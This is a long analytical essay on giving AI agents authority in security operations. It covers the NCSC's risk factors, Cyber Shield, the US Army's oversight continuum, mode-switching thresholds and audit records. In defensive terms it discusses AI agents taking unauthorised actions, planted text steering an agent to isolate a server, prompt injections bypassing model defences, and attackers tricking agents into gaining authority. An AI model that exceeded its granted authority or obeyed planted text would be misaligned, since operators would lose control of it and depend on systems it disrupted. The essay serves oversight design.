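Chismon starts from a maxim by the security researcher Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems". An attacker has to work out technical questions, such as whether an exploit exists for a flaw or how to avoid detection. A defender who wants to take the payroll server offline has to find its owner, agree a time and persuade someone to accept the blame if the pay run fails. Attackers can also let an agent experiment, because they don't have to deal with the consequences if it crashes a server.

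In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Chismon calls it an "inconvenient truth" that AI-enabled attacks will probably grow while automated defence struggles to keep up. He wants defenders to base their plans on their duty not to break their own systems, rather than imitate attackers. They already do this in other work. Testers usually attack an application before it goes live, then report the flaws to its developers. An organisation setting up a SOC settles legal questions and policies first, then exports data from its live systems to a separate platform for analysts to study.

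Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks this overstates attackers' freedom. In Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, he points out that an attacker's agent may hit the wrong target or leave evidence that leads to an arrest. An engineer whose agent breaks the company's remote access faces an outage review or perhaps a lawsuit. Krell's point is fair for criminals the police can reach, but weaker for state-sponsored groups like the one that used Claude Code.

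The expected growth in attacks was not yet visible when Chismon wrote. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reported that by November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded to numerous incidents involving ready-made teams of attacking agents. The victims included federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure.

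Flake's maxim oversimplifies defence, however. ARCD's language models sometimes chose inappropriate actions, and agents still do badly when a decision depends on context. A manager who keeps such an agent away from the payroll server therefore has a technical reason as well as a political one. Better technology would also reduce the political resistance, because the manager would agree sooner to an action that could be proved safe.

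### Five factors and three actions

Donald McFarlane of the security company Xcape, also quoted by Global Security Mag, lists the framework's factors as potency, scope, criticality, rollout confidence and recoverability. The table gives a plain reading of each factor's name and applies it to three actions.

| Factor | Advise an analyst | Block a known malicious domain | Isolate a production server |
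|---|---|---|---|
| Potency: how much does the action change? | Nothing directly | One destination becomes unreachable | The server stops serving anyone |
| Scope: how many people or systems does it affect? | One analyst | Everyone on the network | One server and everyone who depends on it |
| Criticality: how important are they? | Not applicable | Usually unimportant, unless a needed service shares the domain | Very important on the day of a pay run |
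| Rollout confidence: how sure is the team that the change will go as planned? | Very sure | Sure, if logs show no legitimate use | Unsure, unless the team has rehearsed it |
| Recoverability: how easily can someone undo it? | The analyst can ignore the advice | Someone removes the block in minutes | Reconnection may be quick, but a broken transaction may need repair |

The factors rate advice as the safest kind of action, and Chismon's lowest-risk actions are often advisory. But the factors measure the harm an action does to the defender's own systems. An agent that wrongly advises an analyst to close a ticket does no such harm, but if the analyst follows the advice, the intruder stays. Analysts at the university accepted all 38 of the Companion's benign verdicts, so a SOC shouldn't assume that a person will catch bad advice. It should probably rate "investigate this" and "ignore this" as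 different actions.

The risk of blocking a domain depends on how narrowly the agent targets the block. The tunnel address in the university's alert led to one computer, so blocking it would affect hardly anyone else. Blocking Cloudflare's whole tunnel service would also cut off the students' projects.

Isolating the payroll server scores badly enough on the five factors that a person should normally approve it. But Florian Roth of Nextron Systems told Help Net Security that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. The act-or-ask rule includes the damage during that hour, but the five factors don't. A SOC could use the factors to sort its actions, then do the longer act-or-ask calculation only for risky actions where delay would also be very damaging.

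Preparation can improve some of these ratings. A team that rehearses isolating the server will learn whether the isolation works and how long reconnection takes, although the server will remain just as important. Krell recommends that organisations approve classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, each with a clear owner and a tested way to undo it. People would still approve changes with broad or uncertain effects.

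A SOC also needs a rule for combining the ratings, and averaging them would work poorly. Suppose it scores each factor from 1 to 5, with 5 always meaning the most risk. Blocking a domain for everyone might score 2 for potency, 5 for scope, 2 for criticality, and 1 each for rollout confidence and recoverability. Permanently deleting one employee's mailbox might score 3, 1, 1, 1 and 5 on the same factors. Both actions average 2.2, even though the SOC could lift the block in minutes but never restore the mailbox. Requiring approval for any action that scores 5 on recoverability, whatever its average, would be safer.

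Zeltser's *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* sorts actions more simply, into reading data, making changes the AI can undo, sending messages, spending money and deleting things. Isolating a laptop and isolating the payroll server would both count as changes the AI can undo, although Zeltser adds that any action with a wide impact needs approval "however sure the AI sounds". The five factors distinguish the two cases from the start. Zeltser also usefully gives each grant of autonomy an expiry date, after which the agent has to ask before acting until the accountable person renews the grant. Ratings go out of date too, since a server used for testing in March may be running the payroll by June.

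### Proving that a low-risk action is low risk

A risk rating is still somebody's opinion. Chismon wants research into how to prove deterministically, rather than estimate, that "low risk" actions are low risk. ITPro gives two of his examples. In one, AI analyses traffic logs to prove that an organisation knows every route clients use to connect to its systems. In the other, AI takes apart a finished program to establish exactly which network calls it could make. With either proof, an agent could close the unused routes without cutting off anyone who needs them.

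Logs alone would rarely be conclusive, because they cover only the period in which they were kept. Suppose the payroll server contacts the tax office once a year. A 90-day log that starts on a random date has about a 75% chance of missing that connection, and an agent relying on a log that missed it would block the connection. A full year of logs would include it, provided nothing else had changed.

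Taking the program apart avoids this problem, because the code for the annual connection is in the program all year. But this method tends to report too many connections. If a program reads addresses from a settings file, it could in principle connect to any address on the internet, so the analysis may list thousands of connections that the program will never make.

A SOC could combine the two methods. If the logs show legitimate use of a connection, the agent leaves it alone. If a proof shows that the program could never make the connection, the agent blocks it without asking. A person decides about connections that the program could make but that do not appear in the logs. The proof covers only one version of the program and its settings, so the agent should check for updates before relying on it. If an intruder has tampered with the program, it may start making connections that the original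 never could, and the agent should block those.

Most of this work should be done during quiet periods. Chismon hopes such proofs will let organisations automate system hardening and reduce what attackers can reach. Roth recommends a similar approach called "defensive minimalism", in which organisations keep only the ports, plugins and long-lived passwords they can justify, and remove some services altogether.

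The preparation would also help during an attack. If the team has already proved that the payroll server needs only three connections, the agent can cut all the others and leave those three open. The pay run goes ahead, and the intruder loses every route except the three that the team knows to watch. This gives the analyst an option between fully isolating the server and doing nothing.

### Limits on the agent itself

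A list of safe actions is little help if the agent can go beyond it. The NCSC published interim advice on this in August 2026, after several AI systems had taken actions that nobody had authorised. It advises organisations to begin by deciding how much autonomy the agent needs. Heaton's (2026) summary, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, explains that the agency distinguishes humans in, on and out of the loop, but it seems to place approval of each step "on the loop", where most writers would call it "in the loop". A SOC would do better to write down which actions the agent may take without prior approval than to rely on these labels.

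The technical limits should sit outside the AI model, because an attacker or the agent itself may get around the model's own safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity and only the credentials its task requires, preferably short-lived ones. Higher-risk agents should run in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach. DIGIT adds that the network should allow only connections on an approved list, and that a checkpoint can require manual approval for communication outside the agreed boundaries. The strictest of four levels allows no external network access and uses a locally hosted model.

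In the clerk's incident, the agent's credentials might let it disable accounts and isolate laptops but not act on servers. Text planted by the attacker could then cause the agent to try to isolate the payroll server, but the attempt would fail. VIRA's rules of engagement also restrict which actions an agent may select, but credential limits enforced by another system would still apply if the agent broke those rules. When the analyst clicks the button to approve isolating a server, the system could record the approval and issue a credential that works only for that server and expires after five minutes.

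The NCSC also wants a named person responsible for the agent's operation, real-time monitoring and a way to stop the agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access and its link to the model. The controls for restoring an account or reconnecting a laptop must still work after the agent is stopped.

### Cyber Shield

The NCSC plans to apply this kind of automation nationally through Cyber Shield, in which "red" agents would search an organisation's systems for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend them in real time. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, set out the idea in a lecture in May 2026. GCHQ hoped to have the system running within five years, according to The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026).

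A blueprint followed in July. SecurityWeek lists reliable and explainable AI among the blueprint's six core capabilities, along with federated agents, vulnerability discovery and mitigation, and coordinated detection and response. Federated agents belong to different organisations but can identify, trust and communicate with one another. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* also describes national scanning for exposed weaknesses and automated workflows that block known malicious domains and networks.

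The blueprint links explainability to authorisation. The NCSC wants AI that organisations can use confidently in live systems, and that the systems' owners can authorise to make significant changes in real time. To authorise an agent, an owner needs an explanation backed by evidence of how it behaves over many cases, whereas the analyst at 14:01 needs one sentence about one case. The agency's May guidance sets a demanding standard for both kinds of explanation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. For an agent that runs on a neural network, "understand" presumably means predicting what it will do in the situations that matter.

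According to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*, owners keep control of their agents, both inside and outside government, but the agents should also collaborate across organisations. These aims can conflict. Suppose a bank's agent finds an intruder and tells a hospital's agent to block an address. The hospital loses some control of its network if its agent obeys automatically, but waiting for a person to decide makes the warning much less useful. The hospital's agent could instead treat the message as evidence, apply the hospital's own policy, and show operators a line such as "Blocked this address: reported by a bank's agent, no hospital traffic to it in the past year". This would also limit the damage if an attacker took over the bank's agent and used it to send false warnings.

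National blocking spreads a mistake much more widely. Suppose 2,000 organisations share a blocklist, and one in 200 relies on a domain that the list wrongly includes. If they all block it at once, about ten lose something they need. A trial in 50 organisations would have only a 22% chance of including one that relies on the domain. A trial in 500 would have a 92% chance, but would leave the other 1,500 unprotected for longer. It would probably be better for each organisation's agent to check its own logs and ask for approval before blocking anything that its users have legitimately visited, since this local control would make the national system both safer and more acceptable.

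The NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November, describes the programme in *Cyber Shield* (2026) as an effort to build agentic detection, analysis and response. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that the programme will last five years, with the NCSC providing the core platform and data while industry builds the defensive tools. The NCSC's partner is now the culture department, DCMS. Computer Weekly earlier named the science and technology department, but the minister for cyber security now sits in DCMS, as Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* (2026) shows.

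These accounts describe who controls the agents in more detail than who watches them. If industry builds the tools, it will presumably design the operators' screens too. An analyst might then supervise a red agent and a blue agent from suppliers that define "high confidence" or "contained" differently. The NCSC could prevent some of this confusion by specifying common terms and a format for reporting actions through its platform.

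Progress so far is modest. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous fixing of vulnerabilities does not. The NCSC acknowledged that some functions need significant research progress, and in July its plan to "test, iterate, scale" had no timetable. CPO Magazine expects detection to come first and automated responses to breaches much later. In November, techUK, which represents technology companies, was still asking how its members could take part.

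Related projects are further along. Project DROMOS uses the most capable AI models to look for vulnerabilities in government code, much as a red agent would, and its pilot found hundreds of potential issues. According to the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre is separately testing such models in the government's own cyber defence. These projects can give Cyber Shield useful experience, but finding a flaw in code is very different from changing a live system during an attack.

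### The problem book

In September, ITPro expected an "AI for Cyber Defence" problem book soon, as part of the preparations for Cyber Shield. The NCSC does not appear to have published it by early December, so it isn't clear what, if anything, the book includes on operator interfaces or the division of tasks. Problem books are a way to steer research. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Newsletter* (2025) describes another British scheme, HRDO, which periodically releases problem books and funds projects on AI in cyber defence in response to them.

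Chismon's two examples of proof are natural candidates for such a book, but both concern networks and programs, and whether an action is low risk can also depend on the operator. Lifting a mistaken block takes minutes only if somebody notices the mistake, and an analyst who sees 500 correct blocks a day may take a week to notice the wrong one. A research team could measure this by planting mistaken blocks in a realistic exercise and timing how long operators with different screens take to find and reverse them. Those times would give the recoverability rating a figure that reflects how people work. A second experiment could compare task allocations by having the same operators approve every block in one condition and only the unusual ones in another.

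### Objections to the plan

Rik Ferguson of Forescout, who supports the general direction of Cyber Shield, told Professional Security that AI cannot compensate for unpatched systems, poor visibility of assets or unclear ownership of cyber risk. An agent cannot judge how critical a server is if the server is missing from the organisation's records, so it might mistake the payroll server for a spare machine and isolate it without asking for approval.

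The NCSC's advice of 24 November begins with rigorous asset management, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The agency expects agentic defence to become the best answer to automated attacks in time, but wants organisations to put basic security first while the programmes mature. Some servers will still be missing from the records when organisations deploy the agents. A cautious SOC might treat every unlisted machine as critical, but that would also protect a device that an intruder had just plugged in. The machine's history may help the agent decide. If the machine has exchanged ordinary traffic with the finance department for six years, it is probably a forgotten server, and the agent should ask an operator before isolating it. If it first appeared this morning, the agent has much more reason to isolate it.

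Ferguson also wants the plan to be realistic about legacy systems, the old technology that an organisation still depends on. These make up about 28% of the technology estate, according to a January 2026 government plan cited by techUK. An old server may not restart properly after an interruption, and the person who knew how it worked may have retired. It would score badly on rollout confidence and recoverability, so the framework would leave its defence to people. That is sensible for each server, but it means some of the systems that most need a fast defence would get the slowest one.

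The NCSC expects this gap to grow. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), the NCSC thinks that AI will help well-funded, well-staffed defenders most, and that organisations running old systems will fall behind and attract more attackers. In the long term, it favours technology that prevents whole classes of vulnerability, because automated repairs cannot fix insecure foundations. Replacing old systems will take years. Until then, an organisation could let the agent control a firewall in front of the old server, because a firewall is usually much easier to restore than the server. The agent could still interrupt the service by blocking the wrong connection, so its firewall changes would need the same tests as any other automated action.

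More scanning also creates more work. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked whether anyone would rank and fix the findings from a large vulnerability scanner, or whether they would "disappear into the abyss". Without a way to handle their findings, red agents would mainly add to each SOC's backlog. The framework could help if red agents attached a low-risk remedy to each finding that has one. Blue agents could then apply those remedies and leave the difficult findings to people.

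Accountability is harder to settle. The NCSC's May guidance tells organisations to decide before deployment who owns the agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. The guidance summarises *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a longer document by ASD's ACSC in Australia and agencies in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand. A copy of the guidance in New Business also states that humans remain accountable when a system takes an action. This approach suits one organisation with one agent.

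Cyber Shield would divide the work between at least three parties. Suppose the NCSC's data wrongly lists a domain that a hospital uses to receive patient referrals, and a supplier's agent, which the hospital has authorised to block listed domains, blocks it. McFarlane argues that liability should follow control, causation, intent and duty of care, and that several parties may share it. On that view, the NCSC might be liable for the bad entry, the supplier for failing to check it against the hospital's traffic, and the hospital for leaving the block in place after staff complained. The hospital can fairly be held liable for its share only if its operators can see where the entry came from and remove it from their own network without waiting for the NCSC to correct the list.

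## The US Army's proposal to vary oversight with the threat

Under the NCSC's five factors, isolating a server gets the same rating whether the network is quiet or under heavy attack, because the factors leave out the damage caused by delay. The US Army is considering a policy that would let an agent act alone in a crisis even if it has to ask permission in peacetime. The idea came out of AI Table Top Exercise 2.0, a half-day event at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026.

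### The exercise

Senior executives from 14 companies attended, along with officers from US Cyber Command and Army Cyber Command. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) names 12 of the companies: Amazon Web Services, Booz Allen Hamilton, CrowdStrike, Darktrace, Google, Mattermost Federal, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, Veria Labs and Wiz. The other two asked to stay anonymous. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works on technology and national security, helped design and moderate the event, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026).

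In the scenario, set in 2027, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had grown into a cyber war against American military networks. The enemy's AI launched repeated attacks, adapting each to the Army's defences faster than people could respond. The Army asked the executives which existing AI tools would help and how to protect a network that mixes old and new equipment.

Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes the wargame as a seminar. Each executive suggested how to handle the conflict and then took questions from officers and officials. Nobody simulated the attacks step by step, and the discussion produced no definitive answers about autonomy. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, wrote down 19 points to work on, none of which was a product.

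The seminar revealed an unsettled question, and Eubank came away thinking that the command had to decide how much risk to accept from agents. But the seminar couldn't show that less oversight would stop more attacks. No agent isolated the wrong server, and no operator had to notice such a mistake. The scenario also assumed that the attacks would outpace human defenders, so the participants could hardly have concluded that people were fast enough. Many of the companies sell automated defences, and AWS won part of the contract that followed. The Army could have balanced this by having one team represent the units that would lose their systems to a false alarm.

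### The risk continuum and what followed

Two days later, Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, asked reporters whether human involvement should vary with the situation. Under a flood of attacks in wartime, Pugh said, "perhaps there's a different risk appetite than in normal peacetime". Eubank wanted a "risk acceptance continuum", in which people would keep the high-stakes decisions at the peacetime end and agents would make some of them alone at the other. Lohn's team had suggested a similar system in 2023, comparing it to DEFCON, and also did not set the thresholds.

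The Army does not appear to have published such a policy by early December 2026. Meanwhile, Army Cyber Command has been giving its agents more autonomy as they demonstrate their abilities, rather than according to the threat. A governance board decides, task by task, whether an agent may work unsupervised, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes Eubank as saying in October that all of the agents' work still had a human in the loop.

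That phrase may overstate the amount of human oversight. Eubank described people checking the agents' work daily, but also said that an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, each daily check would cover about three months of human work, so a reviewer could only check a sample of it rather than approve each action.

The exercise also led to Project Griffin, an effort to build agents that respond to attacks as well as detect them. The planned system will isolate computers or block traffic when suspicious activity meets specified thresholds, according to Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*. Harper (2026) reports in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* that the Army chose AWS and World Wide Technology in October for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total.

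Griffin's requirements come closest to a working version of the continuum. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* lists adjustable "confidence thresholds" for different levels of response, a "master kill switch" and an undo function. Administrators could lower the thresholds in a crisis and raise them afterwards, but deciding when to do so is harder. Pugh acknowledged open policy and legal questions about autonomous response in AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that the Army is still working out which actions to allow.

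### When a crisis calls for less oversight, and when for more

A commander can have reason to delegate more in a crisis even if they are no more willing to take risks, because waiting for a reviewer does more harm when more requests reach that reviewer. The table applies the act-or-ask rule to the earlier payroll figures, with a 90% chance that the attack is real, and varies only the reviewer's delay and the harm from a wrong isolation.

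| Situation | Cost of a wrong isolation | Delay | Expected saving from asking | Expected cost of asking | Agent should |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | £200,000 | 15 minutes | £18,000 | £11,270 | Ask |
| Crisis | £200,000 | 60 minutes | £18,000 | £31,520 | Act |
| Crisis, and the server has become vital | £2,000,000 | 60 minutes | £180,000 | £31,520 | Ask |

The last row fits poorly with a continuum on which human involvement only falls. Suppose a server schedules ammunition deliveries. Wrongly isolating it might cost £20,000 in peacetime, when the agent should act without asking, but £2 million in a war, when the agent should ask first. A sensible policy would therefore relax approval requirements for most computers in a crisis and tighten them for a few.

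An agent could repeat this calculation for every action, which would make separate modes unnecessary, but its authority would then change from minute to minute and operators would struggle to predict its next action. A mode is cruder but easier to follow, and the commander makes and answers for a single decision. If an attack requires isolating 40 servers and each review takes four minutes, one reviewer needs two hours and 40 minutes to approve every isolation individually. Approving a mode that covers all 40 might take five minutes. That is still too slow to stop an intruder who moves to another machine in 27 seconds, so the agent would also need authority to isolate laptops in normal mode.

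### Who may change the mode, where and for how long

A change of mode could apply to only part of the network. *Cyber C2* (Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, argues that cyberspace is too varied, too easily altered and too fast for people to command unaided. It suggests that commanding at machine speed may require a set of software "command nodes". Each node would plan, act and monitor the results within a bounded part of cyberspace, and would negotiate with the other nodes to avoid conflicts. People would give each node their intent and the limits of its authority in a form that a machine can interpret. The paper diagnoses the problem and leaves the solution to later work, so the nodes are a suggestion rather than a tested design.

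Bounded authority still suits the continuum well, because a commander could speed up the defence of one network and leave the rest alone. In the clerk's company, the grant of authority might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Authorised by | The duty commander, at the analyst's request |
| Evidence | Intruder confirmed on two finance computers; a partner organisation reports the same attack |
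| Where | Finance network only |
| Extra authority | Isolate servers without asking |
| Exceptions | The payroll server |
| Still needs approval | Deleting data, wiping disks, installing patches |
| Ends | 15:15, unless the duty commander renews it |

The operator's screen and the software that enforces the limits should both read this one grant. If someone typed the limits into each system separately, the two copies could easily differ.

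Griffin's requirements give Pentagon and Army administrators control of the thresholds. Salmond and colleagues note that keeping all such authority at the top helps to prevent a local action from having unexpected strategic effects, but would require senior staff to understand the whole of cyberspace, which is impossible. A workable compromise would let the duty commander raise the mode on one network and let any operator there lower it. An operator who lowered it by mistake would do limited harm, because the existing isolations would stay in place and the agent would only have to ask before adding more.

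An agent allowed to act on only one network can still affect people outside it. For example, isolating a login server on the finance network would lock out nurses if a hospital also used that server. The agent should therefore have permission to act only on servers whose users are all inside the chosen network, and should ask about any others.

The agent's training also limits the powers a commander can grant it. Dotterrer and colleagues explain that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning typically have a fixed set of actions, and that adding one means altering the agent's architecture. A commander therefore cannot give such an agent a new action during an attack. Developers would have to train it with every emergency action and use separate software to block some of them in normal mode. They would also have to test it in both modes, since an agent that learned to rely on isolating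 servers may defend badly without that option.

### A rule with two thresholds

The change of mode needs a trigger. Suppose the SOC combines its evidence into a threat score from 0 to 100 and uses a single threshold, so that the agent is in fast mode whenever the score is 60 or more. A score that hovered around 60 would then switch the agent's authority on and off every few minutes.

The remedy is to make the threshold for entering fast mode higher than the one for leaving it. In normal mode, the agent switches to fast when the score reaches an upper threshold U. In fast mode, it switches back when the score falls to a lower threshold L. Between the two, the mode stays as it was. With U at 70 and L at 40, an invented afternoon goes like this:

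| Time | Threat score | One threshold at 60 | Enter at 70, leave at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 45 | Normal | Normal |
| 14:05 | 62 | Fast | Normal |
| 14:10 | 57 | Normal | Normal |
| 14:15 | 72 | Fast | Fast |
| 14:20 | 58 | Normal | Fast |
| 14:25 | 63 | Fast | Fast |
| 14:30 | 55 | Normal | Fast |
| 14:35 | 61 | Fast | Fast |
| 14:40 | 48 | Normal | Fast |
| 14:45 | 38 | Normal | Normal |

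The single threshold causes eight switches and the pair causes two. Once the agent enters fast mode, the score has to fall by at least U − L, here 30 points, before the agent leaves it, and then rise by at least 30 points before the agent can enter it again. Smaller fluctuations cannot switch the mode back and forth. If the score never moves by more than five points a minute, switches are at least six minutes apart. Engineers call this design hysteresis, and heating thermostats use it to avoid turning the boiler on and off repeatedly.

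The SOC can replay past scores and set the gap wider than their ordinary fluctuations. A wider gap also keeps the agent in fast mode for longer. In the example, the agent holds its extra authority for half an hour, although only one reading reached 70. If a commander has to approve the change, reaching the upper threshold triggers a request, and the agent stays in normal mode until the commander answers.

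### When operators lose track of the mode

With two thresholds, the operator can't work out the agent's mode from the score alone. The agent has to ask before isolating a server at 14:10, when the score is 57, but not at 14:20, when the score is 58. An operator who has missed the change may still be waiting for the agent to ask.

This kind of mistake has a long history in aviation. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, while the autopilot was in a mode where the same digits meant a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute.

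It would be better to show the operator what the current mode allows, for example "Agent isolates finance servers without asking until 15:15". This message should appear beside the controls for those servers, where the operator will be looking. The usual suggestion is to display the mode more prominently, but a red banner reading "FAST" would still leave the operator to remember what fast mode allows. The interface should also play a sound when the mode changes, and anyone who starts a shift during fast mode should have to acknowledge it.

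Bounded authority makes this problem harder because eight networks with two modes each have 256 possible combinations, and no operator will remember which one applies. The screen could list only the networks not in normal mode, usually one or none. If half the networks are in fast mode, the commander should probably put all eight under the same grant, which is less precise but easier to remember.

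### When attackers provoke the change

An attacker who knows about the two modes may try to trigger the fast one, because the system will then act on faked evidence without anyone's approval. If the threat score counts alerts, triggering the fast mode takes almost no effort, because a noisy network scan can set off thousands of them.

The attacker might also manipulate the agent directly. Dotterrer and colleagues report that researchers bypassed 12 published defences for language models, with success rates above 90% for most. They also cite a newer model that resisted 99% of prompt injections in its developer's tests. At that rate, an attacker who planted 100 independent messages in the logs would still have a 63% chance that at least one worked. The agent should therefore not gain authority based only on its own reading of the logs.

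The score should instead depend on evidence that is hard to fake. An attacker can add to a count of confirmed intrusions only by letting defenders discover real ones. Reports from other organisations are also harder for an attacker to arrange. The Army's monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity about 90% of the time, according to Pugh, but that figure does not include false alarms, which determine how easily an attacker could provoke a change.

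Asking a commander to approve the change to fast mode adds protection, though a hurried commander can also be fooled. The most dependable protection is to make the extra authority of little use to an attacker. If fast mode adds only actions that people can reverse within minutes, and applies to one network but not its most important servers, a change provoked by an attacker will cause only minor disruption.

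Attackers could also push the score down by stopping all visible activity, then resume once the agent returns to normal mode. The servers stay isolated after the mode changes, which limits what the attackers gain, but the attackers again benefit from human delay. The SOC could therefore keep the lower threshold for a set period after each attack, such as a day, before requiring the score to reach 70 again.

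### When the emergency does not end

A commander who restores normal mode risks being blamed if an attack succeeds an hour later, whereas few people will notice an extra week of fast mode. The commander therefore has a reason to keep renewing the grant.

The Army's account of the threat adds to this danger. TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* quotes Lieutenant General Jeth Rey as saying that adversaries already operate at machine speed while the Army defends its network at human speed. If that describes an ordinary week, the conditions for fast mode are nearly always present, and the peacetime end of the continuum would rarely apply.

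An expiry time helps because the normal rules return if nobody acts. Renewal should require fresh evidence and, after the second or third time, approval from a more senior officer who does not run the network. The SOC could also report how much of each month it spends in fast mode. If the share exceeds, say, a tenth, the "emergency" authority has become ordinary policy, and the governance board should approve or reject it as ordinary policy.

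A grant could expire in the middle of an attack because the commander was too busy to renew it. The screen should warn the commander and a deputy ten minutes before it expires. If neither responds, the agent keeps its existing isolations in place, continues with the actions that normal mode allows, and asks for approval before taking any others. This may slow the defence considerably, but it is safer than letting the authority continue because nobody is there to withdraw it.

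### Handing control back

When the score falls to 38 at 14:45, the agent has to ask again before isolating a server. But the operator did not approve the isolations of the past half hour and may not know about all of them. As at wind-down, the screen should list every change still in force, but the operator also needs to know what is most urgent and what the agent has left unfinished:

| Part of the summary | What the operator reads |
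|---|---|
| Mode | Normal since 14:45. The agent now asks before isolating any server. |
| Decide first | The finance mail server is still isolated. 300 people cannot send email. |
| Still in force | 11 laptops and 2 servers isolated, including the mail server. |
| Already reversed | 3 laptops reconnected after clean scans. |
| Unfinished | The agent is still searching the file server for the intruder's tools. |
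| Unknown | How the intruder got in. |

The summary puts the most damaging isolation first, since a list in order of time would probably make it hard to find among the laptops. The operator would need 52 minutes to review the 13 remaining isolations at four minutes each. The agent could shorten this by grouping laptops with the same infection, as long as it showed any that differed from the rest. Until the operator accepts an item, the agent should keep watching that computer and report any change.

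If Griffin's undo function reversed all 13 isolations with a single button, it would reconnect infected computers along with healthy ones. Each isolation should have its own undo button, next to the evidence that reconnection is safe. The planned system can also patch vulnerabilities, and undoing a patch would reopen the flaw.

The kill switch needs the same summary because it would stop pending actions at the higher levels of response but would not reverse completed ones. An operator who pressed it and saw only "All actions stopped" might reasonably think the mail server was working again.

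### The control deficit

In a crisis, agents would get their widest authority before anyone had seen them use it. This is a form of what Dotterrer and colleagues call the control deficit, a loop that starts when people do not trust agents they can't interpret or secure. Without trust, organisations delay deployment, so policymakers have little experience to base rules on. Weak rules leave the technology open to misuse, and attackers' use of it then increases the pressure to deploy agents whose technical problems remain unsolved.

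The loop is based on the expert judgement of four researchers, who developed it over three months of weekly discussions and did not measure how strongly each part affects the next. It may also be easier to escape than they suggest. Army Cyber Command put agents to work before it fully trusted them, first in narrow roles in a sandbox and then under supervision on the Army's network. Each task adds to the record that the governance board can use to make its next decision.

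That record will be weak evidence about fast mode, though. An agent may make thousands of sound decisions about laptops in peacetime and still misjudge when to isolate servers in a war. Dotterrer and colleagues also note that agents may avoid errors that people make under stress. Neither this advantage nor the agents' weaknesses will show up in routine work.

The Army could get better evidence by rehearsing the change of mode on a copy of its network, with real operators and a mixture of genuine and provoked emergencies. It could vary how often people check the agent. Dotterrer and colleagues, writing about offensive operations, warn that errors build up when people check too rarely, and the right interval for defence is just as uncertain. The Army could also pause the rehearsal at random moments, blank the screens and ask each operator whether the agent may now isolate a server without approval.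 If many of them get it wrong, the display is not ready for a real emergency.

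## Records for reviewing an agent's actions afterwards

A governance board deciding whether to widen an agent's authority has to rely on records of its past actions. For this kind of review, Lohn and colleagues wanted systems to archive an agent's decisions and rationale. The value of such an archive depends on what it contains and who wrote it.

### The record of one isolation

At 14:01:03 the agent isolated the finance clerk's laptop. Nobody approved this beforehand, so a reviewer who later asks whether it was right will depend heavily on the record. Even a good post-mortem display can't show what the system never stored. For this one action, the record might contain:

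| Field | Entry | What the reviewer can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs seen | Unknown device signed in as the clerk, 14:00:00; laptop's first contact with the payroll server, 14:01:00; clerk on month-end payroll work | Whether the agent missed a fact or had a wrong one |
| Model and policy version | Model 4.2, policy 17 | Whether a known fault affected this decision, and which other decisions it affected |
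| Authority in force | Isolate laptops at a score of 0.50 or more | Whether the agent had permission |
| Options considered | Isolate the laptop; block only its connection to the payroll server; keep watching | Whether a less disruptive action was available |
| Action | Command to isolate the clerk's laptop, 14:01:03 | What the agent did, and to which machine |
| Stated reason | "Unknown device, then first contact with the payroll server" | What the analyst read at the time |
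| Result | Isolation tool confirmed at 14:01:05 | Whether the command worked |
| Human intervention | Analyst viewed the isolation at 14:01:10 and left it in place | Whether anyone had a chance to correct it |

The system should copy the agent's inputs and authority into the record rather than link to them, because the linked information may change before anyone reviews it. Suppose the "unknown" device was a replacement phone that IT had forgotten to register. If IT later adds it to the register, a reviewer who looks it up will think that the agent ignored an obvious fact. A copy of what the agent saw would show that the phone was missing from the register when the agent acted.

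The options an agent considered are harder to record for some agents than for others. An agent trained by reinforcement learning typically scores every action in a fixed set, so the system can store the whole list. A language model may mention two alternatives in its text, but reviewers can't tell from the text whether it considered others.

### A three-entry hash chain

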